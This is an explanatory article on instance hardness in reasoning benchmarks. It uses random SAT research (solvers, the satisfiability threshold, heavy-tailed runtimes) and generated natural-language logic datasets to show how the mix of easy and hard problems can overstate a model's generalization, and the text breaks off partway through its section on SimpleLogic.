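# Instance Hardness and Overstated Generalization in Reasoning Benchmarks

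## What instance hardness is and how it affects a benchmark score

Reasoning benchmarks are fixed collections of problems with known answers, such as logic puzzles, mathematics questions or logical formulas. Researchers run an AI model on the collection and report the share of problems it gets right. How well the model does on new problems depends on what those problems are like, and in particular on how hard they are compared with those in the benchmark. Readers nonetheless tend to expect a model that scores 90% to get about nine in ten new problems right. Two puzzles with the same rules and the same number of pieces can differ a thousandfold in the work it takes to solve them. If a benchmark consists mostly of puzzles that take little work, a model can score 90% and still fail nearly every puzzle that takes a lot.

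### Formulas and solvers

An instance is one concrete problem of a given type, such as one Sudoku grid or one formula. Many reasoning tests use constraint satisfaction problems (CSPs), in which each variable must be given a value so that every constraint holds. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the simplest case, since each variable can only be true or false. A literal is a variable x or its negation ¬x. A clause joins literals with "or", so one true literal is enough to satisfy it. A formula joins clauses with "and", so a solution has to satisfy every clause. A formula is satisfiable if it has at least one solution and unsatisfiable otherwise.

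The formula (x)(¬x∨y)(¬y∨z), with three variables and three clauses, can be solved without guessing. The first clause contains only x, so x must be true. Then y must be true to satisfy the second clause, and z must be true to satisfy the third.

A solver is a program that does this for formulas of any size. Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which *Too much information* (Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz, 2022) explains with a worked example. The basic step is unit propagation, which we just used on x, y and z. When every literal of a clause but one is false, the solver makes the last one true. When nothing more follows, the solver guesses the value of some variable, which is called a decision, and propagates again. If propagation forces a variable to be both true and false, the solver has hit a conflict. It traces which earlier settings produced the contradiction, adds a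 learned clause that forbids that combination, and backtracks to an earlier point in the search.

Every clause in the formula (x∨y)(x∨¬y)(¬x∨y)(¬x∨¬y) has two literals, so propagation cannot start, and the solver guesses that x is true. The third clause then requires y and the fourth requires ¬y, which is a conflict. The solver learns the clause (¬x), goes back and sets x to false. Now the first clause requires y and the second requires ¬y, which is a second conflict. No guess is left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The solver met two conflicts on this formula, which has four possible assignments, and none on the earlier one, which has eight.

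Clause learning is more useful on bigger formulas. In Krüger and colleagues' example, with ten variables and eight clauses, the solver has made three guesses when it finds that x₁₀ must be both true and false. The analysis shows that setting x₃ to false and x₈ to true is enough to cause this contradiction, whatever values the other variables take. The learned clause (x₃∨¬x₈) therefore rules out a quarter of all 1,024 assignments at once, and the solver returns to its second guess with x₈ now forced to be false.

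### How to measure hardness

Instance hardness is the amount of work a stated method needs to solve an instance. The crudest measure is size, such as the number of variables or digits, or the number of houses in a puzzle. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses size for four generated tasks, including addition and parity, with sizes from 2 to 500. Size is a reasonable choice there because an efficient procedure exists for every instance and a longer input only means more steps.

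Search space size is the number of candidate assignments before the clues or clauses rule any out. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ. For logic grid puzzles, where a solver must work out who lives in which house and drinks what, *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) gives the count as (N!)^M for N houses and M attributes. Three houses with four attributes make 1,296 candidates and four houses with three attributes make 13,824, although both grids have twelve cells. This measure ignores the clues, so an easy problem can have a huge search space. Extending the chain (x)(¬x∨y)(¬y∨z) to a hundred variables gives more than 10³⁰ candidates, yet propagation still solves it without guessing.

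Counting a solver's conflicts or guesses comes closer to measuring the work it does. Lin and colleagues ran Z3, a widely used solver, 32 times on each puzzle and took the average number of conflicts. A puzzle with an average of zero can usually be solved by one deduction after another. Running time in seconds is the most direct measure, but it also depends on the machine and can depend on luck, because many solvers make random choices. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) used automated search to find instances that slow solvers down. Much of the apparent hardness of one route-planning instance came from the random seeds used during the search, since its median running time was 9.97 seconds on those seeds and 1.31 seconds on fresh ones.

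All these measures except size and search space depend on the solver, and solvers can differ enormously. Fravel and colleagues timed several on a formula stating that 12 pigeons fit into 11 holes with no sharing. The solver MiniSat had not finished after 60 seconds. Another solver, whose preprocessor detects symmetry, needed 0.009 seconds because the pigeons are interchangeable and most of the search is repetition. They point out that in theory no single instance is hard, because some algorithm has the answer stored and returns it immediately. They therefore time several solvers and take the fastest, so an instance counts as hard only if it slows all of them. By that standard, with three solvers, formulas with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses ranged from about 0.01 seconds for a typical random draw to 12.0 seconds for the hardest one their search found. A fourth solver finished the 12-second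 formula in 0.63 seconds.

A conflict count has the same limitation. Verma (2026) notes in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* that it measures what one program did, which can far exceed the length of the shortest proof. A claim that an instance is hard is therefore incomplete unless it names a method. Difficulty is a separate quantity, defined by how often people or models fail on an item or how long people spend on it.

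### Hard problem types with easy instances

Benchmark papers often mention that their problem type is NP-complete, but this doesn't show that the instances in the benchmark are hard. SAT is NP-complete, and Lin and colleagues give the same classification for their grid puzzles. The term means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that a fast method for every instance of the type would give a fast method for every other type whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method. NP-completeness describes how the work can grow in the worst case as instances get larger, not how much work a particular instance takes. For example, the three-clause chain above is an instance of an NP-complete problem but is easy enough for a child to solve.

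*Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) observes that some or even most instances of an NP-complete problem may be very easy in practice. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) describes an industrial case in which engineers used SAT solvers to help validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor, on formulas so structured that they behave nothing like average ones. Drawing benchmark instances from an NP-complete problem therefore guarantees very little about their hardness, which depends on how they are drawn. For random formulas, hardness depends heavily on how close the ratio of clauses to variables is to the satisfiability threshold, the ratio at which formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable.

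### The score as a weighted average

Suppose someone sorts a benchmark's instances into hardness strata, groups with similar measured hardness, and scores each group separately. Write w_h for the share of instances in stratum h and a_h for the model's accuracy there. The shares together are the benchmark mix, and the overall score is

$$A = \sum_h w_h\, a_h$$

A model that gets 99% of easy instances and 20% of hard instances right scores 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 20 = 91.1% on a benchmark where 90% of the instances are easy and 10% are hard. The same model scores 59.5% on an even mix.

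ZebraLogic shows the arithmetic on a real benchmark. It has 40 puzzles for each of 25 grid sizes, and its authors sort the sizes into four groups by search space. The groups hold 32%, 28%, 20% and 20% of the puzzles. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from around the start of 2025, got 97.2%, 92.1%, 78.0% and 42.5% of them right, and the weighted sum is the published overall score of 81.0%. DeepSeek's R1, from the same period, scored 78.7% overall, but it was ahead of o1 on the small and medium puzzles and behind on the two larger groups. A benchmark made only of small and medium grids would have put R1 first. (The comparison flatters o1 somewhat, since Lin and colleagues ran it three times and kept the best result.)

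What a user cares about is a target mix, the shares v_h in which the strata will turn up in the intended use. The benchmark overstates accuracy on that mix by

$$\sum_h (w_h - v_h)\, a_h$$

With two strata, this equals the excess share of easy instances times the accuracy gap between easy and hard instances. In the example, it is 0.4 × 79, or 31.6 points. The problem disappears if either factor is zero. *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about systems that change state, reports accuracy at three difficulty levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.3%, 69.9% and 46.9%, so its average could vary by 45 points depending on the mix of levels. Mistral Large 3 scored 26.7%, 24.5% and 23.8%, so changing the mix would move its average by at most three points.

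The mix can also hide differences between models. If a second model also scores 99% on easy instances but 40% instead of 20% on hard ones, the two models are two points apart on the benchmark with one hard instance in ten, and ten points apart on an even mix. *HyperLogic* (2026) found that three frontier models differed by at most three points on five of seven existing reasoning benchmarks. We can't tell from the averages whether those models are about equal or differ a good deal on the few instances that could distinguish them.

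*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends this formula from separate strata to a continuous difficulty scale from 0 to 1. The distance between a benchmark and the target mix is how far, on average, the benchmark's items would have to move along the scale to reproduce that mix. The gap between two models' scores on the benchmark can differ from their gap on the target mix by at most this distance times L, where L is the fastest rate at which the gap changes along the scale. If the models' gap on the target mix is larger than this bound, the benchmark ranks them correctly. Of 25 popular benchmarks, 10 were at least 0.10 away from an even spread of difficulty. The science test ScienceQA was the furthest, at 0.178.

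Sun and colleagues note that an uneven spread of difficulty is not a defect if it matches the benchmark's intended use. An even spread also does not show that a benchmark is hard. Their scale runs from each benchmark's own easiest item to its own hardest, so a set of uniformly trivial questions could still count as evenly spread. To test whether the spread affects rankings, they cut eight mathematics benchmarks down to a more even spread and compared each one's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. The results were mixed. For Minerva-Math, the rank correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790, while random cuts of the same size reached only 0.649. The average over all eight rose less, from 0.890 to 0.930, because most of the rankings already agreed.

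The overstatement formula assumes that accuracy within a stratum stays the same when the mix changes. This is less likely to hold for broad strata. ZebraLogic's largest group runs from about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ candidate assignments to about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, a factor of more than five million, and a model's accuracy at the bottom of that range poorly predicts its accuracy at the top. Strata with few instances give imprecise estimates. If 10 of a benchmark's 100 instances are hard, an accuracy of 20% on the hard ones rests on two correct answers. An empty stratum has no a_h to reweight. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to a gap in difficulty between neighbouring items can go undetected however often one repeats the test. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the five largest gaps cover about half the difficulty scale.

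### What to ask of a benchmark

Three questions follow for any score that someone wants to carry over to new problems.

1. What is the benchmark mix?
2. Does accuracy fall as the hardness measure rises?
3. What else changed along with hardness?

The mix of easy and hard instances usually results from choices made for other purposes. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes designers selecting items for a range of difficulty, clear wording and verifiable answers. In generated benchmarks, designers make the equivalent choice when they configure the generator. ZebraLogic, for example, has 40 puzzles per grid size, which looks neutral but puts 60% of the benchmark in the two groups with the smallest search spaces.

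We can test whether accuracy falls with hardness only if the hardness measure is independent of the models. Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty from model failures, as do Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *EIP*, which ranks 30 models on 35,550 questions. Such estimates are useful for weighting items, but accuracy falls as estimated difficulty rises more or less by construction. Accuracy need not fall as solver conflicts increase, but there is a reason to expect it to. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search in which the next step and the stopping point both depend on the input. An instance that forces more backtracking gives such a search more chances to go wrong. But a language model may not search the way a solver does, and Verma found no consistent link between solver conflicts and accuracy across three models.

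The last question is the easiest to neglect, but harder instances usually differ from easier ones in other ways too. In random formulas, the number of clauses per variable changes along with the solver's workload, so a model that responds only to how crowded a formula looks could still show a drop in accuracy where one is expected. Larger grid puzzles have more cells to fill, and ZebraLogic counts a puzzle as solved only if every cell is right. A model that gets each cell right 98% of the time, independently, at every grid size would solve 92% of the 2×2 grids and 48% of the 6×6 grids, with the drop due entirely to the number of cells.

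## Random satisfiability: how solver researchers found their tests were easy

SAT solver researchers found that their benchmarks were too easy decades before anyone tested a language model. In 1979 a mathematical analysis suggested that SAT is usually quick to solve, even though it is NP-complete. Four years later, other researchers showed that the formulas in that analysis were so easy that random guessing solves them. Researchers needed roughly another decade to work out which random formulas are hard.

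### Goldberg's result

Goldberg mathematically analysed how a simple backtracking solver performs on randomly generated formulas. The solver guesses the value of one variable after another, undoes a guess when it meets a contradiction, and doesn't use unit propagation. To make a clause, the generator goes through all n variables and, for each variable x, adds x with probability p, adds ¬x with probability p, or otherwise leaves x out. At p = 1/3, every formula of a given size is equally likely, so this choice of p looks unbiased.

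Goldberg proved that for any fixed p the solver's average running time grows only polynomially with the size of the formula. According to the survey *History of Satisfiability*, some people still considered this the definitive result on how SAT algorithms behave on random inputs ten years later.

Franco and Paull pointed out in 1983 that the clauses in such formulas are long and therefore easy to satisfy. With 50 variables and p = 1/3, a clause has about 33 literals, and only one needs to be true. A random assignment makes one literal true for each of the n variables, and a clause is false only if it contains none of these. Each appears in the clause with probability p, so the clause is false with probability (1−p)ⁿ, which here is about 1.6 in a billion. Even if the formula has 1,000 clauses, a random assignment fails to satisfy it less than twice in a million tries.

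Shortening the clauses mostly makes the formulas easy in a different way. For m clauses, random guessing solves nearly all large formulas if p is above ln(m)/n. If p is below half that value, nearly every formula contains an empty clause. No assignment can satisfy an empty clause, so a program can show that the formula is unsatisfiable just by finding one. *Probabilistic Analysis of Algorithms for NP-complete Problems* (Franco, 1984) described two algorithms that do no reasoning. One tries random assignments until one works, and the other only looks for an empty clause. Together they solve nearly every formula from this generator outside a narrow range of p.

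By 1997 researchers had found algorithms that run in polynomial average time for almost every setting of the generator. *History of Satisfiability* calls this "rather disturbing", because engineers found many practical SAT problems extremely difficult. Research on the generator had nearly stopped by then. Some of its formulas are still in a benchmark library at the University of British Columbia, and UBC's *Randomly generated instances* warns that they tend to be much easier than random 3-SAT.

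### Clauses of fixed length

Random 3-SAT comes from another generator that Franco and Paull studied in the same work. For each clause, it picks three different variables at random and negates each with probability 1/2. Its main parameter is the clause density α, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. Franco and Paull proved that at any fixed density, Goldberg's solver almost always needs exponentially many steps to list all the solutions or establish that there are none. Since the solver was the same and the problem was still SAT, the difference came entirely from how they drew the formulas.

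Franco's two trivial algorithms also fail on random 3-SAT at any fixed density. But slightly better algorithms, which use unit propagation and otherwise follow a simple rule, succeed at low densities. Franco had already observed in a 1984 report that random instances are hardest when about half of them have solutions, which happened near α = 4 in the report's experiments.

### How many solutions a random formula has

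A short calculation shows why solutions disappear as the density rises. Take one fixed assignment. The three signs in a random clause have eight equally likely patterns, and only one of them makes all three literals false, so the assignment satisfies the clause with probability 7/8. The generator draws the clauses independently, so the assignment satisfies all αn of them with probability (7/8)^(αn). There are 2ⁿ assignments, which makes the expected number of solutions

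$$E[N] = 2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{\alpha n} = \left[\,2\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{\alpha}\right]^n$$

The term in square brackets equals 1 when α = ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. Above that density, the expected number of solutions shrinks towards zero as n grows. The probability that a formula has any solution can't exceed this expected number, so nearly all large formulas above 5.19 are unsatisfiable. Franco and Paull proved this upper bound on the satisfiability threshold in 1983.

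The true threshold is lower because the average number of solutions can be large even when many formulas have none. For *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, Crawford and Auton (1996) generated 10,000 formulas with 200 variables and 854 clauses, a density of 4.27. Only 49.5% were satisfiable, yet the expected number of solutions at that size is about 48 billion. Since about half of the formulas have none, the satisfiable ones must average about 97 billion each.

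Solutions come in large groups because small changes to a solution usually produce other solutions. When an assignment satisfies a random formula, changing one variable breaks a clause only if that variable supplies the clause's only true literal. The variable appears in a given clause with probability 3/n, and in one of the seven sign patterns that satisfy the clause, its literal is the only true one. Over αn clauses this happens 3α/7 times on average, or about 1.8 times at the threshold. The chance that it never happens is about e^(−1.8), so roughly 16% of the variables can be changed, one at a time, without breaking a clause. With 200 variables, a solution therefore has on average about 32 neighbours that differ from it in one variable, and those have neighbours of their own. When α is between the threshold and 5.19, most formulas have no solutions, but a small minority have so many that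 the average number of solutions stays high.

Mathematicians have narrowed down where 3-SAT formulas change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable, but they have not proved the exact location. *History of Satisfiability* gives proved bounds of 3.52 and just over 4.5. Friedgut proved in 1999 that this change becomes abrupt as n grows, but the proof left open whether its location keeps shifting slightly with n. In 2015, Ding, Sly and Sun proved that for every clause length k above some large, unspecified constant, there is a single threshold density, and that it lies where statistical physicists had predicted. Their theorem does not cover k = 3. The figure of 4.267 for 3-SAT comes from the physicists' approach, which Altarelli, Monasson and colleagues (2008) survey in *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems*. Experiments agree closely, and Crawford and Auton's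 extrapolation to very large formulas gave 4.258.

A sharp threshold does not by itself make a problem hard. Random 2-SAT, where every clause has two literals, has a sharp threshold at exactly one clause per variable, but a fast algorithm solves every 2-SAT formula.

### The easy-hard-easy curve

In 1991 Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, looked for hard instances of several NP-complete problems, including the Hamilton circuit problem of finding a closed route that visits every node of a network exactly once. A network with few links almost never has such a route, and a backtracking program quickly establishes this because most partial routes hit a dead end. A network with many links has so many routes that the program soon finds one. The search took longest in between, near the number of links per node at which routes first become likely.

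They found the same pattern in satisfiability and in graph colouring, where linked nodes must get different colours. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the cheapest round trip, difficulty depended on how much the link costs varied. Many trips are equally good if all links cost nearly the same, while only the cheap links matter if costs vary widely. The hard cases again lay between these extremes.

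Graph colouring was the most instructive case, because earlier researchers had reported that it was almost always easy. Cheeseman and colleagues first simplified each graph. With three colours, for example, a node with only two neighbours can be removed, since a colour will always be left for it. These rules reduced every "hard" graph they had built by hand to a trivial one. But some random graphs could not be simplified this way, and those with a critical number of links per node were very hard. Earlier researchers had missed them because, in the paper's words, "the hard problems are greatly diluted by trivial problems". The samples were small, with 20 networks per setting for Hamilton circuits and about five graphs per setting for the chance that a colouring exists. The paper's conjecture that every NP-complete problem has such a critical setting went well beyond this evidence.

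A year later, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) reported large-scale experiments on random formulas in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*. They agreed that such formulas often seem surprisingly easy, but showed that the right generator and settings produce hard ones. In random 3-SAT, the hard formulas occur close to the density at which half of the formulas are satisfiable. They proposed using these hard formulas to benchmark solvers.

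Crawford and Auton measured the size of the effect by counting branch points, the places where their solver, Tableau, had to try a variable both ways. The table compares their counts for formulas at density 10 and at the crossover, the density at which about half of the formulas of a given size are satisfiable.

| Variables | Mean branch points at the crossover | Mean branch points at density 10 | Ratio |
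|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.8 | 2.6 | 14 |
| 200 | 1,268 | 8.3 | 153 |
| 300 | 44,646 | 23.6 | 1,894 |

Formulas with densities well below the crossover are easy too. Crawford and Auton ran Tableau on a million 200-variable formulas at each of several densities between 1.8 and 3.0. The hardest of these took far fewer branch points than the easiest unsatisfiable formula near the crossover, which took 305.

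The peak gets taller and narrower as formulas grow. In Crawford and Auton's data, raising the density by 0.1 near the crossover lowers the satisfiable share by about 5 percentage points with 20 variables, 17 points with 100 and 31 points with 200. The crossover also moves, from about 4.55 with 20 variables to 4.27 with 200, so 20-variable formulas generated at a density of 4.27 will be mostly satisfiable.

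Low-density formulas are easy because they have many solutions and a wrong guess rarely rules all of them out. Even methods that never backtrack can solve them. One such method only sets variables that always appear with the same sign, which can't make any clause false. According to *History of Satisfiability*, it solves nearly all large formulas up to a density of 1.63. A greedy method does so up to 3.52.

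High-density formulas are easy for a different reason: the solver can rule out a wrong guess quickly. A variable appears in 3α clauses on average, and guessing its value makes its literal false in about half of them. Each of these clauses then has two literals left, and will force a value if another becomes false. An early guess shortens about 15 clauses at density 10, compared with about six at the threshold, and the forced values soon contradict each other.

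Near the threshold, solutions are scarce or absent, but there are too few clauses to expose a wrong guess early. Cheeseman and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the many near-solutions, assignments that satisfy almost every clause but look very different from one another. A backtracking search follows one nearly to the end before it fails, then starts on the next.

High-density formulas are easy only relative to those at the crossover. Tableau's work on them still grew exponentially, doubling with every 68 additional variables instead of every 19.5 at the crossover. At density 10, formulas with 1,000 variables took 26,376 branch points on average, more than 275-variable formulas took at the crossover. A 1988 theorem by Chvátal and Szemerédi explains this growth. At any fixed density above about 5.6, nearly all large random 3-SAT formulas require exponentially long proofs of unsatisfiability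 in resolution, a proof system whose limits also apply to backtracking solvers like Tableau.

### Very hard formulas in easy regions

The curve describes typical formulas, but some formulas are much harder. Gent and Walsh (1994) found a 100-variable formula in a supposedly easy region that took their solver more than 350 million branches, more than it needed for a thousand formulas from the hard region combined. In *The Hardest Random SAT Problems*, also from 1994, they showed that the median follows the easy-hard-easy curve while a few such formulas can dominate the mean. If 999 formulas take 50 branches each and one takes 350 million, the median is 50 and the mean is about 350,000.

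Extremely hard instances like the 350-million-branch formula also occur in other random problems. Gent and Walsh (1996) found that random 3-SAT problems are "usually easy but sometimes extraordinarily hard" in a region where most formulas are satisfiable. Hogg and Williams (1994) reported the same for graph colouring, where the hardest instances were concentrated below the critical number of links, among mostly easy graphs. *Using Deep Structure to Locate Hard Problems* (1992) had presented an earlier model meant to predict where the hardest problems lie and where difficulty varies most.

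An unlucky early guess can produce such cases. Suppose a formula has many solutions, but none in which x is true. A solver that starts by setting x to true turns an easy satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one, and it must search that whole branch before it can correct the mistake. The branch can be very large if the solver assigns the variables that conflict with x late in its search.

Crawford and Auton looked for these formulas with Tableau and found none. They thought the difference came from the order in which the solvers pick variables. Gent and Walsh's solver used a fixed, essentially random order, while Tableau chooses each variable according to the current state of the search, preferring those that will force the values of many others. If so, whether these formulas are hard depends on how the solver searches. This explanation seems plausible for random 3-SAT at these sizes.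 But Crawford and Auton acknowledged that rare hard formulas might reappear with more variables, and Gent and Walsh still found them among formulas with clauses of varying length, even when choosing variables as Tableau does.

Luck matters even on a single instance. Cheeseman and colleagues noticed that a good colouring program took very different times on the same graph near the critical point, because it broke ties at random. Gomes, Selman and colleagues studied this systematically in the late 1990s and found that the running times often have heavy tails. The probability that a run takes longer than t then falls only as a power of t:

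$$P(T > t) \approx C\,t^{-a}$$

If a is 2 or less, the variance of this distribution is infinite, and if a is 1 or less, so is the mean. A real solver always finishes on a finite formula, so its true mean is finite. But the measured average can keep rising as researchers add runs, because each larger sample is likely to contain a run longer than all the earlier ones.

Restarts help a great deal when running times have heavy tails. Suppose a run has an even chance of finishing within 100 steps and otherwise takes a million. Letting every run finish takes about half a million steps on average. Stopping each run after 100 steps and restarting with new random choices takes at most 200 steps on average. *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems* (Horvitz, Ruan and Gomes, 2001) presents statistical models that predict a solver's running time, which can help decide when to give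 up on a run.

For benchmark designers, a solver's time on one run is therefore a poor label for an instance's hardness. Averaging over 32 runs, as Lin and colleagues did for the grid puzzles in ZebraLogic, is much better. But when run times have a heavy tail, one long run can determine the average, so a median is safer.

### How much the curve depends on the solver

The density at which random formulas become hard to solve can depend on the solver, although the satisfiability threshold does not. Coarfa and colleagues (2000) tested this by measuring how the median running time of three solvers grows with the number of variables at fixed densities. For a solver based on backtracking with clause learning, the growth changed from polynomial to exponential at a density of about 3.8, where nearly all large formulas are still satisfiable. For one based on integer programming, it changed at about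 3. The third solver builds a binary decision diagram, a compact representation of all of a formula's solutions. For this solver the change came between 0.1 and 0.5, where a few simple rules are enough to find a solution. Because it has to represent every solution, it doesn't benefit from a formula having many of them, as a solver that needs only one does.

A solver's running time can also vary widely across formulas that should be about equally hard. Brglez, Li and Stallmann tested solvers on classes of equivalent formulas. For a given solver, the slowest time in a class was anywhere from twice to more than 1,000 times the fastest. Another solver could be several orders of magnitude more consistent on the same class.

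Even formulas that experts select as hard may be hard only for the usual methods. *Prioritized Unit Propagation with Periodic Resetting is (Almost) All You Need* (2019) describes a simple prototype solver that combines unit propagation with regular resets. It would have placed second on the random formulas in both the 2017 and 2018 SAT competitions. The formulas weren't trivial, since other entrants had struggled with them, but nobody knew how well such a simple method would do until someone tried it.

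### Lessons for testing other reasoners

Franco and Paull's check is the most transferable part of the episode. They took the formulas on which a solver looked good and asked how well a method with no reasoning ability would do on them. Anyone can run this check on a new benchmark without a theory of hardness. If random guessing or a crude rule scores nearly as well as the system under test, a high score is not evidence of reasoning.

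Crawford and Auton point out that the number of clauses predicts whether a large random formula is satisfiable, so counting clauses is a crude way to answer satisfiable/unsatisfiable questions. Suppose a benchmark has 200-variable formulas with densities (clauses per variable) spread evenly from 2 to 8. A program that answers "satisfiable" below 4.27 and "unsatisfiable" above it would be right well over 90% of the time without reading any literals.

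Choosing formulas at the threshold removes this shortcut but does not guarantee that they are hard to solve. At the threshold, Tableau needed an average of only 2.5 branch points with 25 variables and 6.5 with 50. A test that uses formulas this small, perhaps to fit them in a language model's prompt, can require very little search even at the threshold, where difficulty peaks.

A test can also become easier by accident when each instance is built around a solution chosen in advance to guarantee that one exists. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, note that random formulas built this way tend to be relatively easy. With three variables per clause, the generator has to reject the one sign pattern out of eight that the hidden solution violates. Each variable's sign agrees with the solution in four of the remaining seven patterns, so a variable that is true in the solution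 appears without a negation about 57% of the time. With enough clauses, a solver can recover much of the solution by counting signs.

The 4.267 threshold does not apply to formulas from other sources. Crawford and Auton warn against comparing the density of a scheduling problem, for example, with their results. Cheeseman and colleagues discuss a construction that shows how misleading such a comparison can be. It turns each two-literal clause (a∨b) into the pair (a∨b∨x)(a∨b∨¬x), with a new variable x for every pair. Applied to a large random 2-SAT formula of density 2, which is almost certainly unsatisfiable, it produces a 3-SAT formula of density 1.33, at which nearly all random 3-SAT formulas are satisfiable. The new formula is still unsatisfiable, and it is still easy because one can undo the padding and apply the fast method for 2-SAT. Structured formulas can also be hard at densities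 far from the threshold, like the pigeonhole formulas that MiniSat failed to solve.

A drop in accuracy near the threshold does not prove that a reasoner searches as solvers do. The clause-counting program does no search, yet its accuracy also falls, from almost perfect far from the threshold to chance at the crossover, the density where solver effort peaks. Researchers can distinguish this program from a reasoner that searches by requiring a satisfying assignment instead of a yes or no, or by comparing satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas with the same numbers of variables and clauses.

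## Generated logic problems in plain language: how the sampling method sets the result

Researchers usually give language models logic problems in English rather than as formulas, and they generate most of these problems with a program. As in SAT research, the program's settings determine how hard the problems are. If a model is also trained on generated problems, the settings determine the kinds of problems it learns from.

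Clark, Tafjord and Richardson released the RuleTaker dataset in 2020, and it became a common starting point for work on generated logic problems. Each problem lists facts and rules about invented characters, and the task is to decide whether a further statement follows. For example, if Bob is round, round people are big, and big people are not green, then Bob is not green. Small language models trained on such problems soon got nearly all of them right, and some researchers concluded that the models had learned to reason. The models in this early work are now obsolete, so their scores matter here only for how they changed with the sampling method.

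### Making rule problems harder

In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2021) converted RuleTaker's 130,000 problems to formulas and ran the solver Z3 on them. The median number of conflicts was zero, and the average rounded to zero. The median number of guesses was also zero, so propagation alone settled at least half of the problems.

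RuleTaker's generator almost never produced very hard problems, although its English can describe them. A rule such as "If the cat is kind and the cat is not big then the cat is blue" is a three-literal clause, and with "not" in the right places such rules can express any 3-SAT formula.

To get harder problems, Richardson and Sabharwal generated random 3-SAT formulas and translated them clause by clause. The clause (¬carrot ∨ steak ∨ apples) becomes "If carrot and not steak then apples", and the model has to decide whether all the rules can hold together. Most of the formulas came from densities near the satisfiability threshold, where 40% to 60% are satisfiable. These food problems had 5 to 12 variables, and Z3 encountered a median of four conflicts when solving them.

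The average number of guesses would have given the opposite ranking, since it was 6.6 for RuleTaker and 5.4 for the food problems. A minority of RuleTaker problems must have involved many guesses, but Z3 rarely had to undo one.

Richardson and Sabharwal then built a hard version of RuleTaker, with the same kinds of sentences and only five to seven variables. They tested two models trained on the original. T5's score fell from 97.5% to 57.7% and RoBERTa's from 98.7% to 59.6%, on a test where guessing scores 50%.

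Such models may still be able to learn to solve the hard problems. A T5 trained on hard food problems solved 98.0% of new hard ones with five variables and 95.4% of those with seven. The models in the RuleTaker experiment failed at least partly because nothing in their training resembled the test.

Another experiment kept the problem type fixed and changed only the training sample. Three copies of T5 were trained on food problems with ten variables, then tested on the same test sets, whose problems had five to ten variables.

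| Densities in the training sample | Accuracy on easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Only the extremes | 88.4% | 77.1% |
| Random over a wide range | 89.7% | 78.7% |
| Near the threshold | 92.4% | 86.4% |

Choosing densities at random over a wide range was hardly better than choosing only the easy extremes, presumably because most of the range is easy. Training near the threshold helped on both tests. Testing only on easy problems would have hidden most of the benefit, since the best and worst models are 4 points apart on easy problems and more than 9 apart on hard ones.

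Accuracy also fell as problems grew, whether they were easy or hard. The best T5, trained on problems with 5 to 12 variables, scored 84.9% on easy problems with 30 variables and 72.7% on hard ones. With 50 variables, its scores were 59.1% and 51.8%, close to guessing even on formulas that are easy for a solver.

Problems with many variables can still be easy, however. In a second set of problems, with sentences like "Every doctor who is not a philosopher is a baker", T5 scored 92.9% on problems with 60 to 70 variables. Richardson and Sabharwal built these problems from formulas with five to eight variables by applying the same rules to several named people. This multiplies the variables but repeats much of the reasoning, and Z3 needed a median of only six conflicts over the whole set. Richardson and Sabharwal also note that all their problems are very easy by the standards of SAT research.

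### Richer English

*Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2025) examines whether problems get harder for models as the grammar gets richer. It defines five fragments of English. The simplest has sentences like "Every artist is a beekeeper", and a fast method solves every problem in it. The second adds relative clauses, which makes satisfiability NP-complete. The third and fourth use verbs, as in "Every carpenter admires some writer", and their worst cases provably take exponential time. The fifth adds pronouns, as in "Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him", and is at least as hard.

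Each fragment has its own region where about half of random problems are satisfiable. In the fragments with verbs, the region's location depends on the number of sentences per noun and per verb. Madusanka and colleagues found these regions by sampling and kept only problems from settings where 35% to 65% were satisfiable.

When T5 trained on each fragment separately, its accuracy fell steadily from 88.3% on the simplest to 70.1% on the richest. In a second experiment, it trained on all five fragments together, with the same number of examples from each, and its accuracy ranged only from 86.7% to 82.2%. The gap shrank from 18 points to under 5 although the fragments' worst-case complexity had not changed, which casts doubt on computational complexity as the explanation for the original decline.

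Madusanka and colleagues questioned how difficult their problems are because of this result. Even the richest fragment contains many simple sentences, and these may determine most answers. The researchers report that their theorem prover was much slower on problems from the chosen regions than on random ones, but acknowledge that some problems from those regions are probably still trivial. Worst-case complexity is also a poor guide to the difficulty of problems this small, which have at most 16 nouns in the two fragments without verbs, and at most eight nouns and eight verbs in the other three. The richer fragments also have longer sentences, and sentence length alone could lower accuracy.

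### Two samplers for the same problems

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a large drop in accuracy on problems that never require a solver to guess. The SimpleLogic problems contain facts and rules of the form "if A and B then C", without negation. To solve one, a program starts from the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions hold, and repeats this step until nothing new follows. Each problem has 5 to 30 properties, such as "happy" or "complicated", and needs at most six rounds of this step.

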